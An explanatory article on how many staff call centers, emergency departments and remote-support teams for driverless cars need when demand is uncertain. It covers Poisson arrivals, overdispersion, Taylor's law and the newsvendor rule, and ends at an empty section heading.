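# Staffing for uncertain demand and simultaneous surges of help requests

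## What makes it hard to decide how many people to have on duty?

Call centers, emergency lines, hospital emergency departments and other services that answer requests as they come in have to set their staffing before they know their demand. Planners publish work schedules weeks ahead, and they cannot save idle staff time for a busier day. Koole and Li (2021), in *A practice-oriented overview of call center workforce planning*, point out that a hospital has at least 15 minutes to prepare for a trauma patient, while a call center often has to answer within 20 seconds. A call center cannot react to every fluctuation that quickly, so it schedules more people than average demand would keep busy.

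Extra staff are expensive, since wages make up 60% to 70% of a typical call center's operating costs, according to a 2003 research survey by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum. But waiting times climb steeply when a center has too few people. More than a century ago, telephone engineers found a simple rule for how many staff to add beyond what the average workload requires. The rule works very well when requests arrive independently of one another at a rate the planner knows, and much of the later research deals with services where one of those conditions fails.

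### Load and Poisson arrivals

The offered load is the average number of people who would be busy if no request had to wait. It equals the arrival rate (the average number of requests per unit of time) multiplied by the average handling time (the time one person spends on one request). *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) describes a financial-services call center that received about 2,000 calls an hour at nine in the morning. A call took about six minutes, or a tenth of an hour, so the offered load was about 200.

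With fewer than 200 people, that center would fall steadily behind. Exactly 200 would not be enough either, because calls arrive unevenly. Calls pile up in busy spells, and the time people spend idle in quiet spells can't be used later to clear the backlog (the requests still waiting for a person). The backlog therefore tends to grow without limit unless some callers hang up. The center needs a margin above 200, and the size of that margin depends on how uneven the arrivals are.

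The usual model of uneven demand is the Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently at a known rate. Gans and colleagues explain that it suits a telephone line because many people might call, each is very unlikely to call in any given minute, and each decides independently of the others. Suppose 100,000 customers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of calling during a certain six minutes. The expected number of calls is 100. Because the customers decide independently, their variances add, and the variance of the total is 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or 99.9. This is almost equal to the mean, as the Poisson model predicts, since the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 10, so the count will usually fall between 80 and 120.

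Arrival rates also rise and fall predictably through the day, so planners compute a separate staffing level for each short interval, usually 15 or 30 minutes.

### How many people a load of 100 requires

The staffing rule is easiest to derive by imagining a service with unlimited staff, where someone handles every request immediately. If 1,000 requests arrive an hour and each takes exactly six minutes, the people busy at any moment are those handling requests from the last six minutes, so the number busy is a Poisson count with a mean of 100. Handling times vary in practice, but however much they vary, the number busy in this imaginary service is still Poisson with a mean equal to the offered load.

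When a service has a limited staff, a request has to wait if it arrives while everyone is busy. The chance of that is roughly the chance that the unlimited service would have at least as many people busy as the limited one has on duty. For loads above about five, a normal (bell-shaped) curve describes the Poisson count well enough for this calculation. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.28 standard deviations 10% of the time. If the manager accepts that 10% of requests will wait, a load of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 therefore calls for 100 + 1.28 × 10 = 112.8 people, which rounds up to 113.

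Written generally, the rule is

people on duty = average load + β × standard deviation of the load,

where β expresses how seldom requests should have to wait. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, call the two parts the base level and the safety level; the second part is also known as safety staffing. For Poisson arrivals the standard deviation is the square root of the offered load, *a*, so the rule becomes *a* + β√*a*, the square-root rule. With β = 2 only about 2% of requests wait, and the load of 100 then needs 120 people. Seven more people cut the share of requests that wait from about 10% to about 2%, which is a good bargain for most services.

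The imaginary service leaves out the effect of requests that have to wait. When all the real staff are busy, these requests stay in the system and keep it full for longer, which makes further waits more likely. For the case where nobody hangs up, Green and colleagues give a corrected multiplier of 1.42 instead of 1.28, which raises the number of people needed from 113 to 115. By their formula for that case, a staff of 113 would leave nearly 13% of requests waiting instead of 10%. Callers who hang up reduce the number of people needed. Green and colleagues regard the difference between the two multipliers as minor, which is true for a first estimate.

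Gans and colleagues trace the square-root staffing rule to the Copenhagen Telephone Company, which was using such rules by 1913, and to the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who described the relationship in 1924. They also report tests, in traffic from very light to very heavy, in which the rule rarely missed the best staffing level by more than one person. Those tests assumed Poisson arrivals at a known rate.

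### Why large pools are relatively cheap

Safety staffing grows with the square root of the load, so it only doubles when the load quadruples. The table applies the rule to loads of different sizes, using the normal approximation and a target of 10% of requests waiting.

| Offered load | People needed | Extra people, as a share of the load | Share of time each person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 28% | 78% |
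| 100 | 113 | 13% | 88% |
| 400 | 426 | 6.5% | 94% |
| 2,500 | 2,565 | 2.6% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 10,129 | 1.3% | 99% |

One hundred separate centers, each with enough calls to keep 100 people busy, would need 11,300 people in total, while a single pool taking all their calls would need 10,129. Gans and colleagues show that merging *m* identical centers multiplies the safety staffing, meaning the people beyond the load, by √*m* instead of *m* and leaves the share of callers who wait unchanged. If nobody hangs up, the average wait among callers who have to wait is the handling time divided by the safety staffing. With six-minute calls, merging shortens that wait from about 28 seconds at a center of 113 people to about 3 seconds in the large pool.

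The saving arises because the ups and downs of independent sources partly cancel. Mathijsen (2017), in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*, states the rule for *n* independent sources, Poisson or not. If each source brings an average of μ units of work per period with a standard deviation of σ, the total has a mean of *n*μ and a standard deviation of only √*n* σ, and the service should have capacity for *n*μ + β√*n* σ. If the sources always rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be *n*σ, and safety staffing would have to grow in proportion to the load, with no economy of scale.

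The large pool in the table is efficient but has almost no slack, so a small forecast error can overload it even when the sources are independent. If requests arrive at a rate 2% above the forecast, its load becomes 10,200, more than its 10,129 people can handle, and a backlog grows for as long as the higher rate lasts. The same error would raise the load at the center with 113 people to 102, which would have little effect.

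### Where the extra variability comes from

Arrival counts often vary more than the Poisson model allows. This is called overdispersion, and it is measured by the dispersion ratio, the variance of a count divided by its mean, which is 1 for Poisson counts. At busy hours, calls to New York City's 311 line vary far more than Poisson counts would, as a plot by Hong and colleagues shows.

The general staffing rule still applies to such a service, but with a larger standard deviation. In the earlier example, 1,000 requests arrive an hour and each lasts exactly six minutes. If the count in six minutes still averages 100 but has a dispersion ratio of 4, its variance is 400 and its standard deviation is 20, so the same target takes 126 people. A manager who used the square-root rule and scheduled 113 would see about a quarter of requests wait instead of a tenth. Mathijsen, Janssen and colleagues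 (2018), in *Robust heavy-traffic approximations for service systems facing overdispersed demand*, warn that a model that ignores overdispersion is likely to predict better performance than the service will deliver, which leaves the service short of capacity.

A ratio of 4 can come about in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which of them is at work.

**An uncertain rate.** The planner may be wrong about how often people call, even if callers act independently. Some forecast error is unavoidable. By a formula that Koole and Li give, a planner who knew the rate exactly would still miss the actual count by about 8% on average when expecting 100 calls, and by about 0.8% when expecting 10,000. Koole and Li report that the trade regards a 5% error as the gold standard and that errors are regularly much higher, so in a large service the uncertainty about the rate is much larger than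 the Poisson variation that the square-root rule covers. In an example from Gans and colleagues, if a center plans to keep its people busy 95% of the time and the rate turns out 5% higher than planned, they are busy 99.75% of the time and waits grow sharply. Researchers commonly use a mixed Poisson model, which draws the rate at random and then generates Poisson arrivals at that rate.

Requests may arrive in batches, as when one road accident sends four people to the same emergency department. Demand can then be overdispersed even when the planner knows the average rate precisely. Suppose requests always come in fours and average 100 per period, so there are 25 batches on average. If the batches arrive as a Poisson process, the variance of their number is also 25. Each batch counts as four requests, which multiplies the variance by 16, to 400. The dispersion ratio is 400 divided by 100, or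 4, which is the size of the batch.

A **common shock** is a single event that raises demand from many sources together, even though each source sends its own request in its own time. Green and colleagues mention brokerage call centers on days of political or economic news, and emergency services after a large incident, but exclude such surges because they are inconsistent with their model. A television commercial that shows a telephone number has a similar effect on a sales line, but somebody knows in advance when it will run.

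These causes overlap in practice. In a table of half-hourly counts, a shock that lasts all afternoon looks the same as a rate that the planner estimated badly. Koole and Li go further and treat overdispersion in call centers as mostly forecast error. In their view, a good model that includes marketing campaigns, special days, IT problems and the weather "can reduce the overdispersion enormously" (they note that calls in the Netherlands drop on the first day of nice weather). This is persuasive for campaigns and holidays, which appear on a calendar, but less so for IT failures. A failure can explain a surge of calls afterward, but the schedule was set weeks earlier. The variability that matters for staffing is what the planner cannot predict when committing to a schedule.

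### Help requests from AI systems

AI systems that work under human supervision create the same kind of demand. When such a system passes a question or decision to a person, it makes a help request, and the person who answers is an overseer. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) study remote support for driverless cars, which hand over to a human when they meet more uncertainty than they can accept. They describe the support centers as "essentially a call center for driverless cars". The attraction is that one overseer can serve many cars, whereas a safety driver serves one. But the argument for Poisson arrivals assumed that many different people decide separately whether to call, and a fleet may consist of many copies of one system. A situation that leads one copy to request help may well lead every other copy that meets it to do the same. If they all meet it within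 the same hour, as Waymo's driverless taxis did when a power outage hit San Francisco in December 2025, their requests are no longer independent. A software update can also undermine the assumption that the rate is known, because it can change every copy's threshold for requesting help on the same day, making the past record a poor guide. Requests can also arrive in batches. In one scheme that Daw and colleagues consider, when a car approaches a doubtful stretch of road, a computer simulates what might happen next and sends the different scenarios to many overseers at once, so a single car creates a batch of work.

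## How much more variable than Poisson are real arrivals?

When a planner is unsure of the arrival rate, the true rate may be higher or lower than expected, and the number of requests also varies by chance around that rate. Suppose the planner expects *m* requests in a half hour, and the true rate has a standard deviation of *c* × *m*. With *m* = 100 and *c* = 0.1, the true rate will usually be between 80 and 120.

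On a day when the rate is *M*, the count is Poisson and has a variance of *M*. The average of this over many days is *m*. The rate also differs from day to day, which contributes its own variance of (*cm*)². The two contributions add:

variance of the count = *m* + (*cm*)².

Dividing the variance by the mean gives a dispersion ratio of 1 + *c*²*m*. Mathijsen and colleagues state the same result for any distribution of the rate, with the variance of arrivals equal to the mean of the rate plus its variance. The table shows how 10% uncertainty in the rate affects services of different sizes.

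| Expected requests | Variance from chance | Variance from the rate | Dispersion ratio | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | The same, for Poisson counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 33% | 32% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 14% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 101 | 10% | 1% |

The variance from chance grows in proportion to *m*, while the variance from the rate grows with its square. They are equal when *m* is 1/*c*², which is 100 here. Above that size, extra volume does little to reduce the relative standard deviation of the count, which can never fall below *c*. The same uncertainty in the rate has little effect on small services. A planner would need records of the same half hour on about 800 days to distinguish a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.1 from 1 with any confidence.

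### Why counts within a day move together

Errors in the forecast rate often persist through the day. If a whole day is 10% busier than expected, every half hour in it tends to be busy, so the counts are correlated even though callers act independently. For two half hours with the same mean *m*, the correlation is *c*²*m*/(1 + *c*²*m*), where *c* is the coefficient of variation of the day's rate. With *c* = 0.1, the correlation is 0.09 when the mean is 10, 0.5 when it is 100 and 0.91 when it is 1,000. A large center can therefore estimate fairly well from its counts by mid-morning how busy the rest of the day will be, but a small center can't.

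The correlation also makes the dispersion ratio depend on the length of the interval. In this example, the uncertainty about the rate is 10% for both a half hour and a ten-hour day, but the ratio is 2 for the half hour, with 100 expected requests, and 21 for the day, with 2,000. Ratios from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the intervals and volumes are similar.

Most disturbances do not last exactly a day. Sun and Liu (2020), in *Staffing many-server queues with autoregressive inputs*, mention letters and emails a firm sends to a group of customers, promotions on social media, widespread power outages, and people who redial. The center partly causes the redialing, since callers who give up waiting and try again later add to its recorded arrivals. Heemskerk, Mandjes and Mathijsen (2020), in *Staffing for Many-Server Systems Facing Non-Standard Arrival Processes*, give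 each interval a random "busyness factor" that also depends on the intervals just before it, with weights that fade over time. Hong and colleagues describe this fading dependence as widely documented and cite a 2016 survey of call-center arrivals by Ibrahim and others.

The variance depends heavily on how long a disturbance lasts. Sun and Liu model an arrival rate that drifts at random but keeps returning to its average. In their most variable example, the average is 100 requests per handling time, the rate has a standard deviation of about 14, and a disturbance fades over roughly one handling time. The dispersion ratio is then close to 1 for very short intervals, rises as they get longer, and levels off at 5. If the rate were instead off by the same 14% for the whole day, the ratio would be 21 for an interval with 1,000 expected requests and would keep rising for longer intervals. Hong and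 colleagues report that Glynn, Hong and Zhang (2019) applied this model to Israeli and US bank call centers and found that fluctuations on intermediate time scales could explain the overdispersion there.

### Poisson within minutes, uncertain between days

*Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) analyzes an unusually complete record of every call to a small Israeli bank's call center during 1999. About 450,000 callers asked for a person that year, and at most 13 regular agents worked at a time.

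They first tested whether calls arrive as a Poisson process over short periods. If they do, and the rate is constant within a six-minute block, the calls should be scattered evenly and independently over that block. Between 11:12 and 11:18 on the weekdays of November and December, 420 regular calls came in, and their times fitted this prediction well. The researchers then tested all 48,193 regular calls from those two months. The largest gap between the observed and predicted distributions was less than one percentage point. This is negligible in practice, though it was statistically significant because there were so many calls.

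This is good evidence against frequent batches at that bank, since several calls arriving at the same moment would have upset the even scatter. But it doesn't show that the planner knew the rate, because the test depends only on when the calls in each block arrived, not on how many there were. A bank whose rate doubled on some days would still pass. The rate did vary, and two of the researchers had already rejected a model in which the time of day, the day of the week and the type of customer completely determined it.

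Kim and Whitt (2014), in *Are Call Center and Hospital Arrivals Well Modeled by Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes?*, reached a similar result for a bank call center and a hospital emergency department. Their first tests rejected the Poisson model. They traced the rejections to rounding arrival times to the second, using intervals over which the rate changed too much, and pooling data for the same weekday and hour across weeks with different rates. After they allowed for these, the data were consistent with Poisson arrivals at a rate that changes over time.

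These three problems differ a good deal in how they affect staffing. Rounding creates ties between arrival times, which a Poisson process would almost never produce, but it hardly changes the number of calls in a half hour. Heemskerk and colleagues point out that the mean and variance of the count still match when the rate follows a known pattern, so a predictable rise during the interval does not inflate the variance either. A statistician testing whether arrivals are Poisson at a given rate is right to remove differences between weeks, but a planner can remove only the predictable ones. The unpredictable differences are the uncertainty that the extra staff have to cover.

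Other researchers often cite the two studies as support for the Poisson model. *Can Customer Arrival Rates Be Modelled by Sine Waves?* calls it remarkable that such a simple model is consistent with real arrivals, and Sun and Liu contrast the same two studies with research that reports overdispersion. The two sets of results are compatible, because the mixed Poisson model predicts that arrivals are Poisson once the day's rate is known and that counts are overdispersed across days.

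### Taylor's law

In the formula *m* + (*cm*)², the relative uncertainty *c* is the same at every volume. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing quiet and busy times of day at one service. Hong and colleagues did so for New York City's 311 line, using counts from 96 weekdays between July and November 2017. They divided the day into 144 ten-minute intervals and computed the mean and variance of the count in each interval across the 96 days.

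They then fitted a power law,

variance = *K* × mean^*b*.

Taking logarithms turns this into log variance = log *K* + *b* × log mean, so the 144 points should fall near a straight line with slope *b*. The slope was 1.21, and the line accounted for 97.74% of the variation in log variance. A power-law relationship between variance and mean is called Taylor's law, after a 1961 study of animal populations, and researchers have since found it in internet traffic and stock markets.

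The exponent *b* helps distinguish the causes of overdispersion. It is 1 for Poisson counts and also for the batches of four in the earlier example, which only raise *K* to 4. With an uncertain rate and a fixed *c*, the exponent approaches 2 as the volume grows. New York's exponent of 1.21 is closer to the Poisson value, and it means the variance grows by a factor of 2.3 when the average count doubles.

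Variance grew much more steeply at a bank in Israel. Maman, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Demand for Service*, studied calls to its retail line on 263 regular weekdays from April 2007 to April 2008. They fitted the standard deviation instead of the variance, so their slopes have to be doubled for comparison. For each interval length, the points formed two groups, one before 10:30 a.m. and one for the rest of the day, each with its own line. The figures below are for Tuesdays and Wednesdays.

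| Arrivals | Interval | Exponent of the variance | Growth in the dispersion ratio when the mean grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, or batches of a fixed size | any | 1 | none |
| New York 311 line | 10 minutes | 1.21 | 1.6 times |
| Israeli bank | 5 minutes | 1.45 and 1.59 | 2.8 and 3.9 times |
| Israeli bank | 30 minutes | 1.61 and 1.75 | 4.0 and 5.6 times |
| Uncertain rate with a fixed *c*, very large service | any | 2 | 10 times |

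The bank's overdispersion was also large in absolute terms. At an average of 1,000 calls per half hour, the fitted lines give a standard deviation of roughly 180 to 230 calls, compared with 32 for a Poisson count, so the dispersion ratio is between about 32 and 51.

The bank's exponents are higher for the longer interval, probably because longer intervals have larger counts, and uncertainty about the rate matters more when counts are larger. Maman and colleagues left the exact dependence on interval length as an open problem. Interval length can't explain why the bank's exponents are higher than New York's, since even the bank's five-minute intervals gave higher values than the 311 line's ten-minute intervals. The bank's rate probably varied more, although a difference in call volume may also have contributed.

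The choice of exponent matters a lot for a large service. If a service has a dispersion ratio of 4 at 100 expected requests and its variance follows New York's exponent, the ratio at 10,000 expected requests will be about 10. If instead the planner's relative uncertainty about the rate stays the same, the ratio will be about 300.

The New York data do not settle which of these to expect. The close fit to a straight line is weak evidence, because even Poisson counts would lie near one when their means range from a quiet night to a busy noon. A mixed Poisson model with a fixed *c* gives a curve on the same plot whose slope rises slowly from 1 toward 2, and over a limited range that curve could look like a straight line with a slope of 1.21. The regression also pools all weekdays over five months, so regular differences between Mondays and Fridays count as variability and may push the exponent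 up. Finally, it compares different hours at one service, so a planner who wants to know what happens when the service becomes ten times larger has to assume that growth affects variability in the same way as the change from night to noon. None of these studies has tested that assumption.

### Emergency departments and clinics

Hospital arrivals appear less variable. In the same presentation, Maman and colleagues analyzed 194 weeks of arrivals at the emergency department of Rambam hospital in Israel, from January 2004 to October 2007. They found moderate overdispersion and judged it reasonable to assume that hourly counts have the conventional kind of variability, which the square-root rule can handle. Liu, Kuhl and colleagues (2015) cite Whitt and Zhang's estimate that the dispersion ratio at an Israeli emergency department is about 1.5, after allowing for differences between days of the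 week.

A hospital can have a lower ratio than a bank without knowing its arrival rate any better, because the same percentage uncertainty produces a higher ratio when more arrivals are expected. If the rate is uncertain by 20%, an emergency department that expects 10 patients in an hour has a ratio of 1.4, while a call center that expects 1,000 calls has a ratio of 41. Hospitals' low ratios may therefore be due largely to their small numbers, and the ratio would be much higher for one team serving many hospitals whose rates rose and fell together.

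Appointments can push the ratio below 1. Liu and colleagues report a value close to 0.5 for a clinic at a teaching hospital in South Korea. The ratio is low because the clinic decides in advance when most of its patients will come.

### How much of the excess a forecast removes

Koole and Li regard most overdispersion in call centers as forecast error that a better model could reduce. The opposing view is that much of it is inherent, meaning it could not have been predicted from any information available beforehand. The data from the small Israeli bank give a rough estimate of how much is forecast error and how much is inherent.

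Brown and colleagues built a forecast from 101 regular weekdays between August and December 1999, each divided into 68 quarter hours. Their model splits the variability beyond Poisson into a part that affects the whole day and a part specific to each quarter hour. The model uses the square root of each count, because the square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 0.25 whatever the mean. Any variance above 0.25 on this scale comes from uncertainty about the rate, and dividing the total variance by 0.25 gives an approximate dispersion ratio.

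Including the previous day's call volume in the model cut the squared error in predicting the daily level by about half, and the typical error by about 29%. The remaining uncertainty about the rate was 16% at midday and 25% early in the morning and late in the evening. At midday, this uncertainty added 0.27 to the Poisson variance of 0.25 on the square-root scale, so the dispersion ratio was (0.25 + 0.27)/0.25, or about 2.1. Without the previous day's volume, the ratio would have been about 2.7. If the center had known the daily level exactly, it would still have been about 1.4 because of the variation specific to each quarter hour.

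So a correct forecast for the day could in principle have removed most of the midday excess at this bank, which supports Koole and Li. But the simple forecast removed only about a third of the excess, and a planner who published the schedule weeks ago can't use yesterday's call volume. Brown and colleagues also tried adding the day of the week, with no noticeable improvement. They thought information from outside their data might do better at midday but would make little difference early and late in the day.

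Forecasting has more room to reduce the variability at the larger Israeli bank. Maman and colleagues measured variability around a historical average for the time of day and the weekday, without a forecast, and left forecast errors for later research. Their figures therefore count seasonal changes and long-term growth as random, and would do the same with any effect of events the bank had planned. If a forecaster could bring the average error on a half-hour count of 1,000 down to the trade's gold standard of 5%, the standard deviation would be about 63 calls and the dispersion ratio about 4, far below the 32 to 51 in the raw data but still well above the Poisson value of 1.

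In the variance formula, *c* should measure the uncertainty that remains when the schedule is set. A center can estimate it by comparing the forecasts it had when it set past schedules with the calls that later came in.

### Days missing from the data

A planner who has estimated *c* still needs a distribution for the arrival rate to judge how likely a very busy day is. Jongbloed and Koole introduced mixed Poisson models for call centers in 2001, and the usual choice has since been the gamma distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve with no values below zero. The counts then follow a negative binomial distribution, which is easy to fit. In *Queueing Models with Uncertain Arrival Rate* (2010), a second presentation by Maman and colleagues, the gamma version fitted the large bank's data well, and a statistical test rejected it in only 13 of 192 intervals.

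One of those fits, for the half hour starting at 10 a.m., has an average of 1,726 calls and a relative uncertainty of 18%. Under that curve, the rate would reach twice its average on fewer than one day in 100,000. That figure is unreliable because a year of weekdays contains at most a few hundred observations of any one half hour, which is enough to check the middle of the curve but far too few to check its tail.

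The researchers had also removed many unusual days before their analysis. The bank data exclude holidays with a different daily pattern. Brown and colleagues left out days with gross outliers when they built their forecast, and the Rambam data exclude five weeks of war. These choices are sensible for describing a normal week, since a few extreme days can distort every estimate. But as a result, the measured ratios, even those as high as 51, describe how much ordinary days differ from one another. The researchers would have dropped a common shock large enough to look like an outlier.

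## How many people are needed when the arrival rate is itself uncertain?

The square-root rule is very reliable when the planner knows the arrival rate. But if the rate is uncertain, the rule misses its target, and by much more at a large center than at a small one.

The center with a load of 100 has a staff of 113 if its manager accepts that 10% of requests wait. If the day's average load has a standard deviation of 10% around the forecast, the variance of the number of people needed at a given moment is *m* + (*cm*)², and its standard deviation rises from 10 to 14.1. The 13 extra people then cover only 0.92 standard deviations, so by the normal approximation about 18% of requests wait. At the center with a load of 10,000 and a staff of 10,129, the same uncertainty raises the standard deviation from 100 to 1,005. The 129 extra people cover only 0.13 standard deviations, so about 45% of requests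 wait.

Heemskerk and colleagues correct the rule by replacing the mean under the square root with the true variance. With the multiplier of 1.28 for a 10% target, the smaller center needs about 118 people, five more than the uncorrected rule gives, and the larger one needs about 11,290, an increase of about 1,160. Most of the economy of scale disappears because safety staffing can never fall below 12.8% of the load, however large the center.

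These figures come from the imaginary service with unlimited staff. Whitt (2005), in *Staffing a Call Center with Uncertain Arrival Rate and Absenteeism*, notes that in a standard model a real center has the same number of callers in the system if callers are willing to wait, on average, as long as the average call lasts. More patient callers would make the results worse. The percentages also describe a randomly chosen moment. More requests arrive on busy days, so the share of requests that wait is higher, about 49% instead of 45% at the larger center.

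### Why a good average can hide very bad days

Both corrected schedules meet the 10% target on average. The table shows how they differ in the chance of waiting on days when the load is lower or higher than forecast.

| The day's load | 118 people, forecast load 100 | 11,290 people, forecast load 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% below forecast | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| As forecast | 4% | almost 0 |
| 10% above forecast | 22% | 0.3% |
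| 20% above forecast | 57% | almost 100% |

Service at the smaller center gets worse gradually as the day gets busier. At the larger one, hardly anyone waits on about nine days in ten, but nearly everyone waits on most of the remaining days.

This pattern follows from a theorem of Halfin and Whitt, which Zan, Hasenbein and Morton (2013) use in *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty*. As a center grows, its chance of waiting approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1 only if its spare capacity stays in proportion to the square root of its load. If a planner lists several possible arrival rates that differ by fixed percentages, the gaps between those rates in a large center are far wider than the square root of the load. One staffing level can therefore keep spare capacity in that proportion for at most one of the rates, and for each of the others the chance of waiting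 approaches 0 or 1.

If the load at the larger center is 20% above forecast, which happens about once in 44 days, there is enough work for 12,000 people but a staff of only 11,290. With six-minute requests and no one hanging up, the backlog grows by 7,100 requests an hour, so after eight hours a new request waits half an hour.

A manager who cares about such days can require the center to meet its service standard with high probability instead of on average, as in work by Gurvich and others that Zan and colleagues mention. If the standard is that no more than 10% of requests wait, and the center must meet it on 95% of days, the larger center has to prepare for a load of 11,645, the 95th percentile. With the usual margin for chance, it needs about 11,780 people, 490 more than it needs to meet the standard on average.

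### The newsvendor rule

The newsvendor rule derives the staffing level from costs, unlike a target of 10% or 95%, which doesn't reflect what the extra people are worth. The rule is named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

Let *s* be the number of people on duty and *D* the uncertain load. Each person costs *w* for the shift. If demand exceeds capacity, some requests go unserved, and *v* is the cost of losing as much work as one person could have done in the shift. The expected cost is

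*w* × *s* + *v* × (average amount by which *D* exceeds *s*, counting zero when it does not).

One more person always adds *w*. That person saves *v* if demand exceeds capacity and nothing otherwise, so the expected saving is *v* times the chance that *D* exceeds *s*. Adding people is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is greater than *w*. The cost is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the rule

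chance that *D* exceeds *s* = *w*/*v*.

Suppose a person costs $200 a shift, and each person the center is short means $1,000 of lost work. The ratio of staffing cost to lost work is 0.2, so the center should staff to the 80th percentile of demand. If the number of people needed is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, the 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1,084 people.

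The wages then come to about $216,800. The average shortfall, counting shifts without one as zero, is 11.2 people's work and costs another $11,200, for a total of $228,000. A planner who always knew demand in advance would spend $200,000 on average, so the uncertainty costs $28,000 a shift even with the best schedule. The exact number of people matters much less. A staff of 1,050 would cost about $229,800 and a staff of 1,120 about $229,600, both within 1% of the minimum.

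The best schedule leaves this center short of people on one shift in five. That is acceptable only if *v* captures the harm, and the formula assumes that the harm is proportional to the shortfall. That assumption is reasonable where callers hang up and do not return. If they stay in the queue, a morning backlog delays people in the afternoon, and an overload that lasts twice as long causes about four times as much waiting. Whitt points out that in a model where no one hangs up, any chance that the rate exceeds capacity makes the long-run average cost infinite. A service that has to answer every request therefore needs to base the cost of a shortfall on its duration as well as its size.

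### When each rule applies

The square-root rule covers chance variation at a known rate, and the newsvendor rule, in its simplest form, covers only uncertainty about the rate. *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi, 2010) shows how to choose between them by comparing the load with the relative uncertainty about the rate. For a load *a*, chance variation and uncertainty about the rate contribute equally to the variance when the relative uncertainty *c* is 1/√*a*.

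The dividing line is therefore 20% uncertainty at a load of 25, 10% at a load of 100 and 1% at a load of 10,000. The square-root rule is adequate when *c* is well below this line, and the newsvendor rule is the better guide when *c* is well above it. Near the line, a planner should add the two variances, as in the examples at the start of this section.

In many large call centers, uncertainty about the arrival rate probably outweighs chance variation. The industry's gold standard for forecasts is an average error of 5%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6%. Even for a center that forecasts this well, uncertainty about the rate outweighs chance at loads above roughly 300 when calls last about six minutes.

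Bassamboo and colleagues call the newsvendor rule "surprisingly accurate" where uncertainty about the rate dominates. It is accurate there because chance variation in arrivals adds little to a standard deviation that is already large. In the example with a mean of 1,000, including the Poisson variance raises the recommended staff from 1,084 to 1,088. With a mean of 10,000 and the same 10% uncertainty, the recommendation rises from 10,842 to 10,846. The correction is about four people in both cases, so it becomes negligible as the service grows.

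### Absent staff

Planners are also unsure how many of the scheduled people will come to work. Whitt treats both the arrival rate and the share of staff present as random, then uses a fluid approximation, which treats requests as a steady flow and ignores their chance ups and downs. In this approximation, no one waits if the people present can handle the arrival rate, and otherwise the excess callers hang up.

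The best schedule again balances the cost of one more person against the expected saving, but a scheduled person helps only if they come in. Suppose that 90% of staff come in on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that demand and costs are the same as in the newsvendor example. If attendance were always 90%, the center would schedule 1,084/0.9, or about 1,205 people. Uncertainty about attendance raises this only to about 1,210, because demand varies much more than attendance does.

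Whitt mentions that the weather, for example, might affect both attendance and demand. If absences tend to be high on busy days, with a correlation of −0.5 between attendance and demand, the figure rises to about 1,220. The average absence rate still accounts for most of the extra scheduling.

Whitt's numerical examples assume full attendance. In the main one, the arrival rate is 100, 110 or 120 requests per handling time, with equal probability. For the chosen revenues and costs, the fluid approximation gives a best staffing level of 120 people, while an exact calculation gives 126. If the manager knew the rate would be 120, the best level would be 132. When Whitt multiplied the rates by ten, the approximation gave 1,200 people, which was essentially the best choice.

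Whitt concludes that uncertainty about the arrival rate "can make a big difference" but that it did not affect staffing too much in these examples. However, the uncertainty in them is mild, because the three rates have a standard deviation of only 7.4% of their mean. This is below the 9.5% dividing line for a load of 110, so chance still matters more than uncertainty about the rate. At a load of 1,100 the dividing line falls to 3%, which explains why the fluid approximation works much better there.

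A wider range of rates has a larger effect on staffing. Whitt also applies the formula to a normally distributed rate with a mean of 110 and variances from 100 to 600. At the same costs, the recommended staff rises from about 122 to 139 as the variance increases.

### Tests with demand that changes during the day

Harrison and Zeevi (2005), in *A Method for Staffing Large Call Centers Based on Stochastic Fluid Models*, tested the newsvendor rule on a simulated center whose staff stays the same all day while demand rises and falls. Each day is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and the manager has to set the staff before knowing which. Calls last a minute on average, and about 100 arrive per minute. A person costs $240 a day and can serve 480 callers, each of whom would cost the center $2 by hanging up, for a total of $960. The cost ratio is 240/960, or 0.25, so the center should have enough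 people to meet demand 75% of the time, which takes 115 people.

Harrison and Zeevi then simulated 1,000 days at each staffing level from 90 to 140. A staff of 116 had the lowest average cost, $31,060 a day. The newsvendor calculation had predicted $31,100 for 115 people, and its predictions were accurate to about 1% at every level tested.

The method did less well when demand was constant at 100 calls a minute. Because it ignores chance, it recommended 100 people and predicted a cost of $24,000, while the best staffing level in the simulation was 105, at $26,639. Even so, following the recommendation would have cost only 1% to 2% more than the best schedule. Variable demand raised the lowest achievable cost by about 17%, and no staffing rule could have avoided that increase without better information.

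The rule can also handle several teams with different skills. In another test, one team could answer only one kind of call, and a better-paid team could answer both. The rule gave staffing levels of 54 and 52 people, while the cheapest combination in the simulation was 53 and 54, and the difference in cost was within the simulation's margin of error. In a further test, the arrival rates for the two kinds of call varied at random through the day and tended to rise together. The recommended staffing cost about 0.4% more than the best combination, again within the margin of error.

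These tests are less demanding than they look. When demand is very uncertain, many staffing levels cost almost the same, so a method can do well without finding the best one. Harrison and Zeevi also gave their method the true distribution of demand, which a real planner never has. The tests still show that ignoring chance variation is a small mistake when the rate varies a lot. In the typical case Harrison and Zeevi have in mind, a center is clearly overstaffed or clearly understaffed most of the time, even with the best schedule. They based this view on conversations with people in the industry and say they have no hard evidence for it.

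### Between the square root and a fixed percentage

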